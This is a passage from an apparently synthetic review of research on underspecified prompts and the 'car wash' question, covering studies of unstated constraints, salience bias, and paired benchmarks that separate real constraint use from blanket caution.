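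The finding that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse combines two measurements:

- **Changes of model.** Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim.
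- **Changes of prompt.** When other parts of the prompt changed, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice that for a stated one.

Large drops after a model update were uncommon in both groups, affecting roughly six in 100 unstated requirements and three in 100 stated ones. Many of the requirements are ones that no reader could confidently infer, such as mentioning customer support in a product description, so a model that leaves them out has not missed an inference the user intended it to make.

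Developers can easily overlook such gaps. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a probability p of discovering an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is the share of those inputs on which the model violates it, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the developer notices every violation, the developer needs to review 29 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. If the developer notices only half the violations, that rises to 59 outputs.

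### Stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt is an imperfect remedy, because models can follow requirements less reliably when there are many. When Yang and colleagues stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When they stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. Success on others fell without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%.

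These results show that models don't reliably meet every requirement stated in a prompt, but not that developers should leave requirements out at random. GPT-4o's loss of about 14 points from a crowded prompt is smaller than the average 22.6% loss from leaving a requirement unstated. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and prompts.

Choosing which requirements to state worked better. Yang and colleagues used a search procedure that tried different subsets of the requirements, so it could leave out those a model already met by default. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it raised average accuracy by 3.8% and cut prompt length by more than 40%. But the procedure needs an automatic check for every requirement, so it can't help with one that nobody has thought of.

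This kind of crowding is unlikely in short test items. Laban and colleagues used lists of typically three to five pieces as a control, and most models handled them nearly as well as the original instructions. When an evaluator adds one missing fact to an item, giving away an intended inference is a bigger risk than overloading the model.

### Two studies of graded detail

Two other studies tested prompts at several levels of detail and reached different results. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning tasks with answers, then write a moderately detailed version and a vague version of each task. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague versions to 70% on the moderate ones and 83% on the detailed ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 34% to 51% and 68%.

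The method makes these numbers hard to interpret. Kim told GPT-4 to keep the core question but remove "guidance and constraints" when rewriting the tasks, and used the same gold answer for all three versions. If GPT-4 removed the melting from Jay's snowball problem, "three hours" would be correct but still count as wrong. Nobody checked the tasks or the rewritten versions by hand. GPT-3.5 marked the answers, and Kim did not validate its judgements. Each of the five categories had only six tasks, so one task could move a category's score by 17 points. Kim also wrongly describes o3-mini as a variant of GPT-3.5.

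Kim acknowledges most of these weaknesses and treats the results as directional. Still, adding "Let's think step by step" to the vague prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 72%. That sentence adds no facts about the task, so missing information can't have caused all of the errors on the vague versions.

Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, tested different instructions on the same material. They removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and encyclopedia entries, producing 9,142 gaps, and had 20 open models fill them. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results for qualities such as fluency and consistency with the story, and software measured their similarity to the removed text.

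| Instructions | Judge's rating (1 to 5) | Similarity to the missing text |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the text with a gap | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| A general request to fill the gap | 3.76 | 0.345 |
| A paragraph explaining several sub-tasks | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| The sub-tasks as a list | 3.78 | 0.344 |
| The list plus worked examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |

Nearly all the gain in similarity came from telling the models what the task was. Further detail made little difference, and adding examples lowered both scores. The method is stronger than Kim's. Two people rated 300 of the outputs, and their ratings correlated moderately with the judge's (about 0.6). Across repeated runs of four models, the judge's rating had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.04, so the difference between 3.80 and 3.78 means very little.

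The larger drop at the last level isn't clear evidence that too much detail does harm. That level added examples rather than further explanation, and the effect varied between models. One small DeepSeek model's rating fell from 3.32 to 2.33, while Gemma-2-27B's rose slightly. The test also had no single correct answer.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Kim's vague versions may have left out conditions that determined the answer. Hossain and colleagues kept the surrounding story the same at every level and changed only the explanation of the task. Neither study gives a general rule for how much accuracy an extra sentence of detail will add.

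### Asking instead of assuming

A model that lacks a fact can ask for it if someone is there to reply. In the conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated, models often guessed instead, even though relevant questions carried no penalty. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask questions. The average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Scores rose by nearly 7 points on the Python task but fell by 6 on the tool-calling task.

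Requiring coding agents to ask questions had a larger effect. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and used GPT-4o to shorten each issue by removing details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the shortened issue and no one to ask, and with the shortened issue and a simulated user who had the full text. In the last condition, the prompt required the agents to ask questions, because otherwise they mostly didn't.

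All six models solved significantly more shortened issues when they asked questions, with gains of up to 74%. Asking questions brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' breakdown implies a wider gap in absolute success, with Claude Sonnet 4 solving about 62% of the shortened issues when it asked questions and Llama about 5%.

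Two features of the test may have exaggerated the benefit of asking. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out from the code. And GPT-4o removed more technical detail than people usually leave out when they write vague issues. Even so, no model did as well after asking as it did with the full issue.

Agents also need to recognise when a question is necessary. Otherwise, they will either guess when they should ask or bother the user with questions about a complete request. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked whether models could tell shortened issues from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) performed well.

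More recent work focuses on which questions to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask more useful questions about underspecified software tasks, aiming to reduce the burden on users. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent plays a freelancer who questions a simulated client before building the software. Its prompt tells it to inspect the existing code first, ask about one decision at a time and avoid a generic questionnaire. The prompt also tells it to treat the current code's behavior as evidence of what the client wants, not as proof.

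## The car wash question and the prompts that change its answer

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four AI assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. According to Jo, a thread about the post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 943 comments. The gold answer is "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, an unstated constraint like the melting ice cream in Ravi's errands.

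### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, which sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway, ran a large early test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put Kévin's question to 53 models with no system prompt. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. Wunderlich asked each model once, then ten more times.

On the single run, 11 models were right and 42 said "walk". The ten further runs gave these results:

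| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models: 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 7 or 8 | 3 (GPT-5, GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

A single run could make a model look better or worse than repeated runs did. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run and wrong on the next ten, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first run and then right six times. Ten runs still leave a lot of doubt, because a model that is right all ten times could have a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

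The question is also a poor guide to general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. Sonar reached its one correct answer by arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food uses energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In the later runs it gave much the same argument but concluded "walk". A model can also be right because it tends to recommend driving in general, which a paired version of the question would reveal.

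The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but the results above put the number at 46. The comparison is loose because ten runs of one model measure its consistency, while the survey counted people who each answered once. Opper concludes that giving models better context makes them more reliable, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for supplying context. It has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

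### Whether the question says enough

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes two camps in the public reaction. Sceptics took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders blamed an unclear prompt. The defenders have a point, because Kévin never said where the car was, and "walk" is a sensible answer if it was already at the car wash.

The models' stated reasons suggest that few answers took this into account. Opper's *10x run results* include a model that chose "walk" ten times out of ten because walking would save fuel and avoid having to find parking. Walking saves fuel only if the user has a car at the starting point, and unless the user owns two cars, that is the one that needs washing. A minority of answers addressed where the car was. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which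 works if the car is already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash but still chose "walk".

Grice's account of conversation can support either side. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, uses it to argue that when a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the speaker is with the car and that the car works. But somebody standing next to a dirty car has no need to ask whether to drive it to the car wash, so a listener who expects questions to have a point might suspect an unusual situation. "Drive, unless the car is already there" would cover both possibilities, but Wunderlich's forced choice ruled it out.

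Most people in the survey chose "drive" without being told where the car was, which is weak evidence that readers are meant to infer the constraint. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think". If everyone who chose "walk" pressed a button at random, then about as many people chose "drive" at random, which leaves only 43% who worked out the answer. A better test of the objection is to tell a model where the car is.

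### Six prompts for one model

Jo ran an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after seeing InterviewMate, a program Jo had built to coach people during job interviews, answer "drive" to the car wash question when other systems said "walk". InterviewMate's system prompt had several parts, so Jo tested combinations of them, running each combination 20 times. The question gave the distance as 100 metres, following an existing set of car wash tests.

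| Added to the question | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role (expert adviser) | 0 |
| The role and a profile of the user | 6 |
| The role and the STAR frame | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the profile | 19 |
| The role, STAR, the profile and further background | 20 |

The profile described a user called Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. If Sonnet 4.5 had been answering "walk" because it assumed the car was already at the car wash, the profile should have changed its answer. The model still answered "walk" in 14 of 20 runs, so the missing location explains at most some of its errors.

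STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a method job applicants use to organise their answers. The prompt told the model to describe the situation, name what had to be accomplished, choose an action that would achieve it and give the result. It added no facts about the car. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Jo concludes that writing down the goal before choosing an action led the model to the correct answer.

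That is plausible, but Jo didn't test a frame without a goal step, so some other feature of STAR could be responsible. Extra length alone probably doesn't explain the result. With only the role, the model was wrong every time, even though it took a median of 7.6 seconds to reply, almost as long as the 7.9 seconds with STAR.

After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" In the runs with no system prompt, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that the question almost reveals the answer, but the model could still connect washing a car with bringing it along once the question drew attention to the link. Together with the STAR result, this suggests that a habitual response to short distances explains the wrong answers better than a missing ability does, at least for Sonnet 4.5.

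Twenty runs are enough to distinguish STAR from the profile. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 97% for STAR and 12% to 54% for the profile, and Jo's significance test gives a probability of 0.001 that a difference that large would arise by chance. The scores of 17, 19 and 20 are too close to distinguish. Jo credits the profile with adding ten percentage points to STAR's score and the further background with adding another five, but those gains are only two runs and one run.

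More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the findings more general, because every run used the same question. The findings show that a frame changed one model's answer to one question about a car. Jo goes further and suggests that adding context is the wrong first response to reasoning failures. To support that, Jo would need to test many questions with different unstated constraints, including some where the model actually lacks a fact it needs.

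### The same frame in a longer prompt

A few weeks later, InterviewMate began to give the answer "walk". In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the frame again on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, which included the role and STAR, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, then 100 out of 100 in a second batch. When the same frame was placed inside InterviewMate's production prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

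The production prompt cast the model as a job candidate, asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and told it to "lead with specifics". Jo argues that such instructions made the model state a conclusion before it had reasoned. A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so an early "walk" influences what follows. In one manual test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven there and ended by recommending driving.

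That reply fits Jo's explanation well, but it wasn't typical. Jo also checked whether each response mentioned, before or after its answer, that the car had to be at the car wash. With the production prompt, only 7 of 40 did. The word limit may have left no room for the steps, or the role of job candidate may have led the model to treat the question differently. The two prompts differ in all these ways at once, and Jo didn't test any prompts that changed only some of them.

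The 100% score is also hard to credit to STAR, because Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without it. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, reports that Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered a similar question with no added instructions. That was a single run in which the model could reason at length before answering, whereas Jo's tests ran with extended reasoning off. STAR may have helped the newer model less than the older one, or not at all.

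Jo withdrew part of the first paper as a result. The early experiment had tested STAR in a short prompt, and Jo now accepts that it didn't validate the prompt InterviewMate used.

### The pull of the stated distance

Most wrong answers focused on the distance. In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such errors in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They call the problem salience bias, in which prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate and overlook a condition that the task depends on.

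The paper opens with the car wash question, but its evidence comes from SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car with petrol. Each request includes prices, times or quantities that invite a calculation, with an average of about six numbers per request. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and doesn't produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing on 54.8% of requests, and eight models passed on less than 30%.

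Scores fell as the number of figures in a request rose, for every kind of impossibility. Wu and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple model:

P(avoiding the trap) = σ(μ − Λ)

Here μ is the strength of the evidence that something is wrong, Λ is the combined pull of the numbers, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the item response formula. If μ is 1 and each number adds 0.5 to Λ, the chance of avoiding the trap is 73% with no numbers, 50% with two and 12% with six. The formula assumes that numbers never help, so it restates the hypothesis and can't confirm it.

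The pattern in the scores is a correlation across different requests, and those with more figures may also be longer or harder in other ways. The failure rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues kept requests that strong models had failed and rewrote those that were too easy. They say the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They retested four models on cases in which the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. The models passed more than 90% of the time when the researchers revealed the problem or asked about the relevant fact separately from the task. This test left out cases in which a model never noticed the problem, which are the most similar to a plain answer of "walk". Jo's follow-up question is better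 evidence for those cases, though it covers only one model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *The Model Says Walk*. When they hid the distance in the car wash question, all seven open models they tested shifted towards "drive". Altering the goal of washing the car had smaller and less consistent effects. A long distance can also lead models to the right answer for the wrong reason. When Opper moved the car wash 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 votes were for driving, and models justified driving by the length of the walk.

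Wu and colleagues tried three standing instructions on two models, and all three raised scores. An open-ended instruction to check first whether the task was feasible helped most. A rigid format that required an explicit verdict on feasibility helped least, perhaps because the models filled it in and then answered as before. This seems at odds with Jo's success with a fixed frame, although that frame concerned the goal rather than feasibility. Every SaliTrap request contains a trap, so the scores could also have risen because the instructions made the models more likely to object to any request.

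### Later models and a famous question

Horrocks has kept the longest record of how answers changed over time, with 89 runs in consumer chat products between March and May 2026. Horrocks worded the question slightly differently ("My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away.") and ran most configurations once per date. Of the 89 answers, 34 were wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all answered "walk" in identical words with extended reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 answered "drive" with it on.

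GPT-5.2 also answered correctly with extended reasoning off when Horrocks used it through Microsoft Copilot. The prompt there also included an instruction to ignore outside documents and use only its own reasoning, which Horrocks credits with preventing the stock reply. Horrocks also thinks Microsoft's software affects the answer. Either the instruction or the software could have led to the correct answer, or the single run could have been lucky.

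Results for models released since July 2026 are hard to find. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models with a published answer, chose "drive" in a one-run poll by Opper. A correct answer from a recent model is hard to interpret because the question and its solution have been widely available online since February. A model trained on those pages could repeat the solution without working it out, a problem researchers call contamination.

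Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted by IBM, says the question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". IBM offers no measurements to support this. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll, found that 37 of 50 models still chose "walk", so many models got it wrong even after the question became well known. But the poll included older models such as Llama 4 Scout, whose training ended before Kévin's post, and their answers are not evidence of what newer models have learned. Horrocks notes the same uncertainty about Anthropic's models, which did well in the May runs.

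Models that search the web can find the answer without training on it. In another poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose "drive" and cited reports that most AI models fail the "car wash test". The correct answers in Wunderlich's February test are less suspect, at least for models without web search, because those models had probably finished training before the question spread.

To test whether a new model can make the inference, an evaluator needs a question that isn't famous. Li and colleagues asked about filling a car's tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. They worded each of these questions and the car wash question six ways, and six of their seven models gave only 9 correct answers out of 108 in total, so the error isn't limited to Kévin's wording. Those questions are now public too, so an evaluator could instead ask whether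 to walk or drive to a depot 60 metres away where a hired van is due back. A model that answers "drive" for the car wash and "walk" for the depot has probably memorised the first answer.

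## Testing whether a model uses an unstated constraint or only answers cautiously

A model that answers "drive" to every question about a short trip will pass the car wash question without taking the car into account. It will also pass the petrol station and tyre shop questions, since "drive" is the correct answer to those too. Opper's and Jo's counts of "drive" answers can't rule this out.

The current version of *The Model Says Walk*, by Li and colleagues, mainly tests whether a model uses an unstated constraint by changing the question so that the constraint no longer applies and checking whether the answer changes. In one of their early pairs, the first question has a user who needs the car washed before a road trip, and the second has a user who needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter. A model that uses the constraint should answer "drive" to the first and "walk" to the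 second.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

The check needs two probabilities. p_A is the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, such as driving to get the car washed. p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint, when the other action is the right one. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

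S = p_A − p_R

Accuracy on the edited questions is 1 − p_R, so the average accuracy over both halves of the pairs is

balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Ordinary accuracy on questions like Kévin's is just p_A. Four invented models show the difference.

| Invented model | p_A | p_R | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always respects the constraint, even when there is none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
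| Always takes the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses the constraint correctly every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary accuracy, the always-cautious model ties with the one that uses the constraint. On balanced accuracy, it does no better than a coin.

Li and colleagues applied these measures to ten models on CORE-100, a set of 100 paired everyday choices in English. They used the model versions available in July 2026 and asked each question seven times.

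| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 |
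| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, so it ranks first on ordinary accuracy. But it chose the constraint-respecting action 18% of the time when the constraint did not apply. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91, which puts it fourth. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second because it chose that action unnecessarily only 12% of the time.

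Li and colleagues also took each model's most frequent answer to each question and counted the scenarios in which that answer changed correctly between the two halves of the pair. It did so in 84 of the 100 scenarios for DeepSeek R1, 82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Only three scenarios separate second place from fourth, so the exact ranks shouldn't be given much weight. The kind of error is more informative. In its other 19 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-respecting action in both halves, and it never chose the shortcut in both. Llama 4 Scout was needlessly cautious in 39 scenarios and chose the shortcut in both halves of another 19.

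Balanced accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad. That suits a test of whether a model uses the constraint, but a user may consider it worse to walk to the car wash and be unable to get the car washed than to waste a little petrol driving to collect a gift card.

### Changing the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres

Before building these pairs, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with the car wash question itself on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked the question with 14 different distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a question about going to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance.

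They didn't let the models write an answer. The software started the reply with "Final:" and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means that walking and driving are equally likely, +2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, and −2.2 means the same odds for driving. Repeating a prompt gives the same score, so only the wording can add noise. Each point is an average over five phrasings.

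If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash curve should be flat and below zero at every distance, while its coffee shop curve should start above zero and fall. If it ignores the goal, the two curves should be the same. The results were between these two patterns.

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Driving first favoured at, car wash | Driving first favoured at, coffee shop |
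|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

All seven car wash curves fell as the distance grew. Each had much the same shape as the same model's coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. The goal of washing the car therefore did count towards driving, but as one consideration among others, which a short distance could outweigh. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving from the start, favoured it more strongly as the car wash got further away.

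A high correlation shows that distance affected a choice it shouldn't affect, but not how large the effect was. Any two straight lines that slope downward correlate perfectly, even if one is steep and the other nearly level. Li and colleagues ran a similar sweep over the price of a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service. The paired curves again moved together, yet five of six models made the right choice at every price.

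Reading off the first word also prevents the models from reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" in all six phrasings of the car wash question at 100 metres, while Qwen3-32B preferred it in none. On CORE-100, models could write before choosing. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 48% of the CORE-100 questions in which something has to be at the destination, and Qwen3-32B on 60%. The questions differ, but the sweep isn't a reliable guide to what a model will answer in normal use.

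Li and colleagues repeated the sweep for the petrol station and the tyre shop, and the curves were again similar in shape. The tyre shop results are harder to interpret because the gold answer is doubtful. The user has a flat tyre, and elsewhere in the paper Li and colleagues give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something infeasible. For Qwen3.5-27B, the tyre shop curve was only 0.2 below the coffee shop curve, which could mean that the model ignored the goal or that it reasonably treated the flat tyre as a reason not to drive.

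Altering the distance had a larger effect than altering the goal, but how much larger is hard to quantify. For Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the distance phrase with a vaguer one had 1.2 times the effect of doing the same to the goal phrase. With opposite phrases, the ratio was 9.2. But the vaguer distance, "not far from my home", still suggests walking, while the opposite one puts the car wash 100 kilometres away. An earlier version of the paper gave headline ratios of 8.7 to 38, but the current version treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

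### Four versions of each question

The gift card question is a poor match for the car wash question because it changes both the purpose and the object, and adds a friend's birthday. It comes from the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), an earlier set of 500 prompts by Li and colleagues, in which paired prompts differed in length by 10 words on average. HOB's version with the constraint stated was no better, because it was a different question, about how to get the car to the car wash.

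For CORE-100, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios so that the two halves of a pair differ in one fact and by no more than two words in length. They then added two more versions of each. An invented item on the same pattern looks like this:

| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies | "I'm collecting a couch from a shop 200 metres from my flat. Should I carry it home or hire a van?" | Van |
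| Constraint removed | The same, with "cushion" for "couch" | Carry |
| Constraint stated | The first version plus "The couch is far too heavy to carry." | Van |
| Irrelevant clause | The first version plus "The couch is a dark shade of grey." | Van |

The irrelevant clause matches the stated constraint in length, grammar and position, so both suggest to the model that the couch matters. If mentioning the couch's colour helps as much as mentioning its weight, the improvement comes from drawing attention to the couch rather than from the information in the clause.

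Three of the four versions have the same right answer, so a model that always hired the van would score 75% averaged over all four. Claude Opus 4.6 does best on one measure that covers all four versions, giving the right answer all seven times on 95% of the 400 prompts, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (94%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (92%). Both of those models beat it on the pairs.

### Checking the questions on people

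Twenty trained annotators who had not written the paper answered the questions. Five annotators answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five chose the intended action for each version. Two more annotators compared the versions in each pair and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

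Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 were kept. Several of the others had constraints that didn't reliably hold. One depended on a jeweller not replacing watch batteries, though many do, and another on household bleach being no use for a swimming pool, though it can be used there. A model that ignored the supposed constraint in those two cases would have been right, or at least reasonable. A third scenario relied on the rules for passport appointments at post offices, which the raters didn't know.

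HOB's own car wash scenario was also one of 15 that still failed after the single rewrite the rules allowed. That isn't good evidence that Kévin's question is unclear, because the problem may have been in the version without the constraint.

On the 100 scenarios that passed, the annotators chose the constraint-respecting action 96.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8% of the time when it didn't. Their selectivity was 0.867 and their balanced accuracy was 0.93, about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, which inflates the human score. Because at least four of five raters had to agree on each half of a scenario, balanced accuracy could not have been below 0.80. Testing a new group of people on the finished set would give a fairer comparison.

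A smaller weakness is that the same annotators served in all three rounds, so they sometimes rated a repaired version of a question they had already seen. Another is that Li and colleagues used Claude to draft and repair the texts, which could favour Anthropic's models, although those came only fourth and sixth on the pairs.

The models did worst on questions of the car wash type, in which an object must be at the destination. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on those 16 scenarios and above 0.92 on each of the other types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. The average p_R was about the same as for other types, so the models missed the constraint more often on these questions. Tang's *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, reports an average of 40% on implicit physical constraints. It has no matching questions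 without the constraint, so it can't show how many of the correct answers came from caution.

### What stating the constraint changed

Stating the constraint helped the weaker models and left the stronger ones almost unchanged.

| Model | Constraint unstated | Irrelevant clause added | Constraint stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.967 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.984 |
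| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The gain over the irrelevant clause was 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.11 for Qwen3-32B, and at most 0.07 for the other seven models. The irrelevant clause by itself never raised a score by more than 0.001 or lowered one by more than 0.023. So the gains came from what the added clause said about the couch, not from a longer prompt or an extra mention of the couch.

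The three models that gained most could act on the constraint once they had it, so most of their earlier errors came from failing to infer it. Stating the constraint therefore tells the model what it was supposed to infer. A high score on the version that states the constraint also doesn't show that a model hires the van only when necessary, because a model that always hires the van gets full marks too. CORE-100 has no version that states the opposite fact, such as that the cushion is light enough to carry. Such a version would show whether models drop their caution when told that the constraint doesn't apply.

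### Looking for the constraint inside the model

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), three members of the same team, asked whether a model that misses the constraint has registered it at all. They trained a linear probe, as Pecher and colleagues had, to tell from the internal activity of two open-weight models whether each had just read the version with the constraint or the one without it. On scenarios that it hadn't seen in training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

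The probe's success is weaker evidence of knowledge than the paper's title suggests. The two versions contain different words, so a probe can succeed by detecting traces of the wording, even if the model has not inferred what the wording implies.

To test cause and effect, Li, Krishnan and Padman ran a second experiment. They ran a model on the version with the constraint stated, copied its internal state at one layer, and pasted that state into a run where the constraint was unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 590. On questions without the constraint, the same change shifted the log-odds by only 0.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect in either case. They conclude that the failure lies in routing, meaning that the information is present but doesn't reach the decision. The Qwen3-14B result fits that account reasonably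 well. The GPT-OSS-20B result is hard to interpret, because they changed only one layer and the relevant information may have been spread over several.

A model's written answer can clearly show that it noticed a problem but failed to act on it. Wu and colleagues report that on the impossible requests in SaliTrap, GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but still complied 44% of the time, and avoided the trap only 27% of the time.

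### Instructions that tell the model to check

If models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it, an instruction to look for constraints might help. Jo's STAR frame appeared to help with the car wash question. But such an instruction could also make a model more cautious in general, and the paired questions are the only way to distinguish that from using the constraint.

Li and colleagues tested four instructions on four models, putting one instruction at a time before the CORE-100 questions. The table gives the change in selectivity.

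| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.013 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| List the conditions the goal requires | +0.027 | −0.010 | −0.044 | −0.019 |
| Break the goal into steps or resources | +0.010 | +0.041 | −0.014 | −0.056 |
| Imagine that the most prominent resource is missing | +0.026 | −0.311 | +0.009 | −0.070 |

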